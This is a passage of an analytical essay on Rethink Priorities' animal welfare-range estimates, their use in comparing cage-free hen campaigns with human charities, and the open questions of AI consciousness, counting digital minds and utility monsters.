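The estimates for pigs and chickens hardly changed. The mean for shrimp rose by about 40%, although the new mean is nine times the old median. The old distribution for shrimp had a low median and a long upper tail, whereas the book's means and medians are close together. The change for shrimp is therefore much larger for anyone who used the medians than for anyone who used the means.

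Fischer fairly describes the basic methodology as unchanged, but bringing back the equality model makes a difference for invertebrates. With the 2023 probability of sentience for shrimp, that model alone contributes 0.1 × 0.31 ≈ 0.03 to the mean, as much as the entire old median. The book has no estimate for silkworms.

### If welfare is more than pleasure and pain

Many people think that friendship, knowledge and achievement make a life better, beyond the pleasure they bring. If so, humans have sources of welfare that chickens lack, and the estimates for animals are too high. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* tries to set an upper limit on this error using the case of Tortured Tim, who is in extreme physical pain but still has friends, knowledge and meaningful work.

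Suppose pleasure and pain alone can move Tim's welfare between −50 and 50. The torture takes him to −50. His other goods surely don't make his life good on balance during the torture, so they must be worth less than 50 in total, and adding them extends his range from 100 to at most 150. But torture may also destroy some of these goods, such as his autonomy. If it destroys half, the full set could be worth up to 100, which would make the range 200. Allowing for equally large non-hedonic bads, such as being violated, brings the range to 300.

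The human range is then three times as large as under hedonism. If a chicken can have none of these other goods and bads, its relative range would fall by two thirds, from 0.33 to 0.11. Rethink Priorities allows for a factor of ten to be cautious.

The factor of three depends heavily on what share of Tim's other goods survives torture. If only a tenth survived, the same reasoning would allow the full set to be worth 500, and the welfare range could be 11 times the hedonic range. Someone who thinks that love and achievement are worth little to a person in agony, but a great deal otherwise, has no reason to accept the factor of three.

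Rejecting unitarianism would also justify a discount, though the Tim argument doesn't establish how large it should be. Rejecting unitarianism means holding that some individuals' welfare matters more than others', which Rethink Priorities considers very hard to defend.

### Traits that come in degrees

The method scores each trait as present or absent, although many vary in degree. Brobin notes that shrimp and bonobos are both social, but that bonobos probably have far more complex social lives. Since humans set the maximum score, ignoring such differences tends to make animals look more similar to humans than they are.

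Rethink Priorities accepts this. For reversal learning, researchers could at least measure how quickly an animal learns. For parental care, however, the team saw no way to score a human against a chicken without introducing a bias towards humans, so it used a yes-or-no score, although the resulting error remains.

The score depends partly on how finely the researchers divide up abilities. Brobin argues that if the list had 5,000 traits instead of 48, cognitively sophisticated animals would probably outscore other animals by more, because they have a greater number of narrow abilities. It is also unclear why an animal with half the traits should have experiences half as intense, rather than an eighth as intense, as in the models that cube the total, and nobody has an independent measure of intensity to decide between these models.

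Critics have also noticed that most of the 2023 medians can be approximated by a much simpler formula:

median ≈ share of proxies present × probability of sentience

The nine models rank species consistently, which the *Moral Weight Explainer* presents as a striking finding. This is unsurprising, since most of the models use the same list of traits, and models that share data tend to give similar rankings whether or not the data measure the right thing.

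Replying to Brobin in June 2026, Fischer agreed with all of the limitations and called the models "toy models" that no one should trust on their own. He thinks they make sense only alongside a more general argument. Assuming hedonism, he expects differences between species to be small, and he thinks anyone who claims a large difference has the burden of proof. This is probably the main point of disagreement. Someone who initially expects a chicken's feelings to be a hundredth as intense as a human's will find little in the trait scores to change their mind.

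### Missing data

For many traits and species, the reviewers found no research. In these cases, the simulation counts the trait as absent, which lowers the estimates, especially for fish and invertebrates. The team also gave animals no credit for abilities that humans lack, such as sensing magnetic fields.

Another objection is that the estimates may be too high. The review found very few studies showing that an animal lacks a trait, perhaps because positive results are easier to publish. Rethink Priorities calls this a good objection and thinks it could justify a discount of 25% to 50%, but not 90%. Even that discount may be too large, because a trait that nobody has studied already adds nothing to an estimate. The bias can raise an estimate only if the published positive findings are too favourable.

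### Counting neurons instead

Some people would rather weigh animals by how many neurons they have. According to Shriver's *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, the philosopher William MacAskill suggested this as a very rough heuristic in a draft of his book *What We Owe the Future*. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken has 220 million, so on this view a unit of human welfare counts about 390 times as much as a unit of chicken welfare.

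Chickens can still win by force of numbers. In Shriver's example, a funder can raise the welfare of ten humans or 5,000 chickens by two points each. The humans gain 20 units, and the chickens gain 5,000 × 2 × 0.00256 ≈ 25.6. (Shriver gives 12.8 and favours the humans, but that calculation leaves out the two points per chicken.)

Neuron counts are available for far more species than most behavioural data, and they roughly match people's intuitions about which animals matter more. Rethink Priorities considers three arguments that they also track something morally important:

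- **Intelligence.** Animals with more neurons tend to be more intelligent. But few people think a child's pain matters less because the child would score lower on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even dull suffering, since a person can remind themselves that the pain will soon be over.
- **Amount of consciousness.** More neurons might produce more intense experience. One study linked greater sensitivity to pain with a thicker cortex in one region, but others linked more pain with less brain volume. Brain scans suggest that the pattern of activity matters more than the number of active neurons.
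- **Minimum capacity.** Every ability relevant to welfare needs some minimum number of neurons. But bees, with very few, play and can recognise objects across different senses. It makes more sense to test for the abilities directly.

These replies are good objections to the view that intensity is strictly proportional to the number of neurons, for which there is hardly any evidence. They don't show that counting traits works better. Rethink Priorities still recommends using neuron counts as one part of a combined measure, which is why it gives them a weight of one ninth.

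Critics think one ninth is too little weight to give neurons. Fischer has replied that the project could give them considerably more weight without changing the results much. He says that even a 20% credence that animals have a welfare range of zero would cut the estimates by much less than a factor of ten.

The reply can be tested with the figures for chickens. The mean estimate of their welfare range is 0.368 without the neuron model, and Duffy puts their neuron ratio at 0.002439. An arithmetic average multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, while a geometric average raises each number to the power of its weight and multiplies the results.

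| Weight on neurons | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| One ninth | 0.327 | 0.211 |
| 20% | 0.295 | 0.135 |
| 50% | 0.185 | 0.030 |

Fischer is right if the average is arithmetic, because neurons would then need a weight of about 91% to cut the chicken estimate tenfold. With a geometric average, a weight of 46% is enough. The difference is much larger for shrimp, whose neuron ratio is about one in a million. At equal weights, the arithmetic average for shrimp is 0.105 and the geometric average is about 0.0005.

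The arithmetic average suits someone who thinks one of the two models is correct, doesn't know which, and wants the expected value. The geometric average better suits someone who sees both as noisy measurements of the same quantity, either of which could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred. The arithmetic average also depends on whether the human or the chicken is fixed at 1, which is known as the two-envelope problem. Fischer's reply therefore holds for the method the project chose, but it doesn't settle how much neurons should matter.

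The two approaches may also be more similar than they appear. In a comment on Brobin's article, Vasco Grilo reported that raising an animal's share of human neurons to the power 0.188 reproduces the book's estimates fairly well. For chickens, this gives 0.32, compared with the book's 0.40. With this exponent, doubling the number of neurons increases the welfare range by only 14%, whereas strict proportionality would double it. Brobin suggests that the fit arises because animals need more neurons to have more of the listed abilities. If so, the match is evidence about how neurons relate to abilities, but not about how either relates to the intensity of pain.

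## Using welfare ranges for funding decisions and for AI systems

Funders can use welfare ranges only after someone converts them into the units used for human programmes. Rethink Priorities converts them into DALYs and illustrates this with a campaign that gets egg producers to move hens from conventional cages to cage-free barns.

### What a cage-free year is worth

For the illustration, Rethink Priorities assumes a chicken's welfare range is 10% of a human's. If human welfare runs from −50 to 50, chicken welfare runs from −5 to 5. A caged hen is halfway to the worst possible state, at −2.5, and a cage-free hen is a quarter of the way there, at −1.25. Moving a hen from a cage to cage-free housing therefore improves her welfare by 1.25 points for a year.

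Averting one DALY is worth the distance from neutral to full health for one year, which is 50 points on this scale:

1.25 ÷ 50 = 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 DALYs per hen per year

Moving forty hens for a year would therefore do as much good as one year of healthy human life. With the project's median range of 0.332, it would take twelve. The 50% and 25% are also assumptions, and they matter as much as the range. If cage-free hens were 40% of the way to the worst state rather than 25%, the gain would fall from 0.025 to 0.01.

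The example also assumes that the best and worst states are equally far from neutral. In each row below, the chicken's range is still 10% of the human's:

| Human welfare | Chicken welfare | Gain per hen | DALYs per hen per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | −5 to 5 | 1.25 | 0.025 |
| 0 to 100 | −9 to 1 | 2.25 | 0.0225 |
| −50 to 50 | −9 to 1 | 2.25 | 0.045 |
| −90 to 10 | −9 to 1 | 2.25 | 0.225 |

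Rethink Priorities discusses the second case but gives 0.225 for it, which is ten times too high. As long as the human range stays symmetric, assuming that a chicken can suffer more than it can enjoy itself changes the answer by at most a factor of two. The answer rises to nine times the symmetric figure only in the last row, where humans can also suffer far more than they can flourish, which makes a year of full health a small unit.

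### The 1,000-fold claim

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated that cage-free campaigns had spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar, for about two years each. GiveWell's top charity at the time could buy a year of human life for about $100. With 0.025 DALYs per hen per year, the comparison is:

- campaigns: 200 × 2 × 0.025 = 10 DALYs per dollar
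- top charity: 1 ÷ 100 = 0.01 DALYs per dollar

That is a ratio of 1,000. In 2023 an outside critic reached a similar ratio using Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges and a newer analysis of the campaigns. The critic urged Open Philanthropy to move towards spending most of its near-term budget on animals. By the critic's count, animals had been getting about 17% of it.

A gap that large remains even after some large philosophical discounts. Someone who thinks pleasure and pain make up only 1% of what matters in a human life would cut the ratio from 1,000 to 10, as would someone who counts a unit of human welfare 100 times as much as a unit of chicken welfare. A person who held both views would favour the human charity. Doubts about sentience make less difference. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for putting the probability that chickens are sentient below 30%, and lowering its own estimate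 of 90% to 30% only divides the ratio by three.

Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's global health and wellbeing grantmaking, replied that its own estimates put the gap within one order of magnitude, not three. She considered a gap of that size to be within the margin of error, and gave three reasons for the difference:

- The campaigns still available were about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in the earlier analysis, because funders had already covered many of the strongest opportunities.
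- Open Philanthropy didn't use Rethink Priorities' moral weights. Its own were lower.
- The critic's case relied on a much wider welfare range than Open Philanthropy assumed.

The third reason deserves more attention than it got. Oehlsen calculated that the 1,000-fold claim treats 0.85 hen-years of better conditions as equal to one year of human life. Each hen-year would then be worth about 1.18 DALYs, 47 times the figure in Rethink Priorities' example. (At $100 per year of human life, this also implies fewer than ten hen-years per dollar, compared with 400 in the 2016 estimate, so the two versions reach 1,000 by different routes.)

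The median welfare range can't produce 1.18 DALYs if human welfare is symmetric, because the distance from a chicken's worst state to its best would then be worth 0.66 DALYs a year. If the reform covers a quarter of the way from the worst state to neutral, and chickens and humans have the same skew, reaching 1.18 DALYs requires the worst human suffering to be about 14 times as bad as full health is good. Many people would accept that ratio for torture, but it is a judgement about human suffering, and counting chickens' traits provides no evidence for it.

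Open Philanthropy's lower weights were also poorly supported. They drew partly on work by its researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who in 2022 called his numbers "extremely made up" and said it wouldn't be hard to produce more reasonable ones. Commenters in the same exchange asked why Open Philanthropy gave no weight to the results of several Rethink Priorities studies it had paid for. One answer was that a funder can think research is worth funding without being convinced by it.

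Jeff Kaufman argued in a *Discussion thread* (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum that reasonable moral weights could differ from Rethink Priorities' by many orders of magnitude. He pointed out that anyone who values one human above a whole beehive already differs by three orders of magnitude. At Rethink Priorities' median welfare range for bees, 0.071, fourteen bees have as much at stake at a given moment as one person. Another commenter asked how else to generate the weights, since most people who reject the numbers seem to decide that the conclusion feels wrong and then divide by 1,000 or 10,000. This is a fair complaint about how people choose their discounts, but it doesn't make it easier to accept that a beehive could outweigh a person.

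### What the funder does now

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and appears not to have published its current moral weights. In 2023 Oehlsen said the funder set separate bars for animal and human programmes and was unsure whether it should try to equalise the value of the last dollar spent on each. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a practice of equalising marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas". The letter credits the funder's work with improving the lives of over 3 billion farm animals, but it doesn't explain when the funder equalises returns across cause areas or how much weight it gives a hen relative to a human.

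The funder's $4.5 billion commitment to GiveWell's recommendations has made the question more pressing. Reid's reasons for the latest commitments are the burden of malaria, the time grantees need to expand and the expected arrival of other donors. He also expects the extra money to make GiveWell's marginal grants less cost-effective. If animal campaigns were more cost-effective than those grants in 2023, the gap will grow unless spending on the campaigns also rises fast enough to use up their best opportunities.

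### The two-envelope problem

Suppose a funder thinks there is an even chance that a chicken's welfare range equals a human's and an even chance that it is a hundredth of a human's. With the human set at 1, the chicken's expected range is:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505

The funder could just as well set the chicken at 1. A human then has a range of either 1 or 100:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5

On this calculation a chicken counts for 1 ÷ 50.5 of a human, or about 0.02. The chicken's weight has fallen by a factor of 25, although the funder's beliefs haven't changed. If the funder must choose between sparing one human or ten chickens from suffering that is equally severe relative to what each can feel, the first calculation favours the chickens by 5.05 to 1 and the second favours the human by the same ratio.

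This is the two-envelope problem, named after a puzzle in which similar reasoning seems to show that you should swap whichever of two envelopes of money you hold for the other. Each calculation assumes that one individual's welfare is the same amount under both hypotheses. If the human's welfare is fixed, the second hypothesis means that chickens feel very little, but if the chicken's is fixed, it means that humans feel an enormous amount, and that possibility dominates the average. A geometric average gives 0.1 whichever unit the funder fixes, but it isn't an expected value, so a funder who wants to maximise expected welfare can't simply switch to it.

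Rethink Priorities fixes the value of a human and measures other animals against it. The researcher Carl Shulman, who commented in the same exchange but wasn't speaking for Open Philanthropy, argued that this choice largely determined Rethink Priorities' conclusions. He compared an elephant with a fruit fly. When an elephant is rewarded or hurt, its brain may adjust millions of times as many neural computations as a fly's. If the fly's value is fixed at 1, a 1% chance that moral importance grows in proportion to those computations makes the elephant's expected value at least 10,000. If the elephant's value is fixed at 1 instead, the same 1% chance barely lowers the fly's expected value. Shulman added that the second procedure would also let thermostats outweigh insects, and eventually electrons outweigh everything.

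Rethink Priorities replied that it had considered the problem at length and still thought its approach worth developing. It also argued that animals with larger brains might feel less, because an intelligent animal can work out what to avoid and may not need intense pain to keep it out of danger. Since some hypotheses imply that larger brains increase feeling and others that they reduce it, the expected gap between elephants and flies might be a factor of hundreds or thousands, but perhaps not of 100,000 or a million. Rethink Priorities said that any good method should keep an unlikely hypothesis from deciding the result just because it posits the largest difference.

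Shulman answered that he wasn't talking about a tiny chance. The reply also doesn't explain the choice of unit, since how much the possibility that flies feel more than elephants counts itself depends on which animal's value is held fixed.

A better defence of the human unit is that people know what their own pain is like, whatever theory turns out to explain it, and nobody knows a chicken's pain in that way. If the only uncertainty is how a chicken's pain compares with human pain, 0.505 is the right answer. The defence fails if the theories also disagree about how much human pain matters, as they do if moral importance depends on the amount of computation. It therefore covers uncertainty about whether chickens have a certain trait, but not Shulman's hypothesis. In the example with even odds, changing the unit would reduce a 1,000-fold advantage to about 40-fold. Shulman still favoured more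 money for animal welfare because so few other funders support it.

### How likely is it that an AI system is conscious?

Extending the calculation to AI systems would take three numbers:

expected weight = probability of sentience × welfare range × number of individuals

Rethink Priorities has worked on the first with the Digital Consciousness Model, which estimates the probability that a system has any subjective experience (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026, *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*). A system could be conscious without anything feeling good or bad to it, so the probability of sentience may be lower.

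The model starts with 206 indicators, such as whether a system represents itself differently from other things or can solve unfamiliar visual puzzles. Experts estimate the probability that the system has each one. The indicators are evidence for or against 20 broader features, including attention and intelligence, and those features are evidence for or against consciousness.

How much a feature counts as evidence of consciousness depends on which of the model's 13 "stances" on consciousness is used. These range from scientific theories to the informal view that a system is conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person. A feature is strong evidence when it is much more common in conscious systems than in others. The model runs each stance separately and averages the results, giving more weight to the stances that a panel of 13 experts found more plausible.

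Every system starts with a 1/6 prior probability of being conscious. The likelihood ratio in the last column measures the evidence alone, with values above 1 favouring consciousness and values below 1 counting against it.

| System | Median probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 28.33 |
| Chickens | 0.49 | 4.6 |
| Language models of 2024 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with fixed scripts | 0.006 | 0.05 |

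The evidence counts against consciousness in the 2024 language models, but not decisively. Four of the 13 stances favoured consciousness, and the medians ranged from 0.02 to 0.57, with the highest coming from the stance that looks for cognitive complexity. Chickens scored higher than the models on every stance except that one and the person-like one, where a system trained on human writing has an advantage.

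Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious. They chose a prior of 1/6 partly because it makes differences between systems easy to see. With the same likelihood ratio of 0.43, a prior of 1/2 would give about 30%, and a prior of 1% would give about 0.4%. The figure for humans is only 0.85 because the model leaves out the fact that people know they are conscious, which shows how artificial the setup is.

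The chicken figure is also far below the 0.90 that Rethink Priorities used for the probability of sentience in its welfare ranges. A ratio of 4.6 gives 0.90 only if the prior is about two thirds. Anyone who used 0.08 for an AI system and 0.90 for a chicken in the same funding model would mostly be comparing two choices of prior.

The survey data are also limited. Sixteen experts assessed the language models, but only six of them assessed every indicator, and only two experts assessed chickens. The model treats related indicators as independent, so it can count the same evidence twice. The 2024 systems predate reasoning models, so the results are weak evidence about the systems people use now.

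*The Economist* applied the model in August 2026, using the same indicators but with updated data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version. The evidence can change quickly. The News' *Could AIs become conscious* reports that some language models already have something like a "global workspace", a structure that circulates information between parts of a system, and that nothing prevents developers from adding more features that count as evidence under theories of consciousness.

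*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, October 2026) presents a second Bayesian model and sorts theories by the level at which they locate consciousness, from behaviour and computation through physical causal structure to the living organism and its environment. This makes the main disagreement clear, since a language model can do very well at the level of behaviour while lacking everything that a theory about organisms requires.

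### Counting digital minds

In a 2025 survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, many of the 67 experts expected digital minds to multiply fast and thought that, within a decade of the first one, their combined capacity for welfare might match that of billions of humans. To forecast this total, the respondents had to guess how much each mind could feel as well as how many minds there would be.

A headcount of AI systems would need a rule for what counts as one individual. A company may train a single model, run thousands of copies of it and hold millions of conversations at once, and the individual could be the model, the copy or the conversation. If each individual had a welfare range near 1, counting conversations instead of models would multiply the total by millions, even though the computers would be doing the same work.

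Shulman raised a version of this problem in the exchange with Rethink Priorities. He imagined one highly integrated AI mind that directs billions of robot bodies. If each separate mind counts about equally, the integrated mind has a billionth of the weight that the same robots would have if they ran independently. Shulman thought that treating it as even a tenth as important as the independent robots could be a moral catastrophe. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that because current AI systems are swarm-like, even if they were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong kind to make them persons.

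### The missing welfare range

Nobody appears to have published a welfare range for an AI system. Fischer has held that comparing the experiences of AI systems and animals is intractable if hedonism is true, though not on other theories of welfare.

The method used for animals doesn't carry over to language models because it relies on traits that plausibly evolved together with pleasure and pain, in an evolutionary history that humans and chickens largely share. A language model can describe agony in detail because people have written about agony, so its fluency doesn't show how intense its feelings are, if it has any. If welfare consists of getting what one wants, researchers could at least study which goals a system pursues and what it gives up for them. If knowledge and achievement are good in themselves, researchers could measure those too. With either approach, they would still need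 a way to convert their measurements into human welfare.

The probability and the number of copies are of little use without a welfare range. With a probability of 0.08, chosen purely for illustration, a million copies of a model would count as much as 80,000 people if their welfare range equaled a human's. They would count as much as 80 people if it were 0.001 times a human's, and as much as 80 million if it were 1,000 times a human's.

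### Minds that matter more than humans

A range of 1,000 is a serious possibility. If welfare grows with the amount of computation that rewards and punishments affect, as Shulman thinks it might, giant AI minds could have much more expected welfare than humans. Under unitarianism, a funder would then have to put such a mind's interests ahead of those of hundreds of people. Philosophers call a being like this a utility monster, meaning one that gains so much from every resource that maximising total welfare requires giving it everything.

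Many people would reject the sums for this reason. Hoel and Aguirre consider current neural networks unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture, and argue that granting them personhood would be unjustified and disastrous. But the risk of disaster is a reason not to build such minds or not to give them rights, rather than evidence about what they can feel. Rethink Priorities similarly argues that practical conclusions about animals depend on many other assumptions, which are just as suspect as the welfare ranges if the conclusions seem wrong.

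Someone who wants to protect human interests however the welfare calculations turn out has to give up either unitarianism or the aim of maximising total welfare. Shulman accepts this. He doesn't expect an impartial hedonist to favour humans, and he thinks the case for focusing on them has to rest on other grounds. A funder who gave up unitarianism for this reason would find it hard to keep using it against people who discount chickens' welfare.

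Funding decisions may soon depend on these questions. *Digital minds in 2025* reports that Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner, now appears open to supporting work on digital minds. Shulman doesn't prioritize moral weights in his own work because he expects the most important decisions to come after AI has helped the sciences of mind mature. Shiller and colleagues expect that within several years policymakers will have to decide how to treat AI systems, and they doubt that researchers will agree on a theory of consciousness by then.
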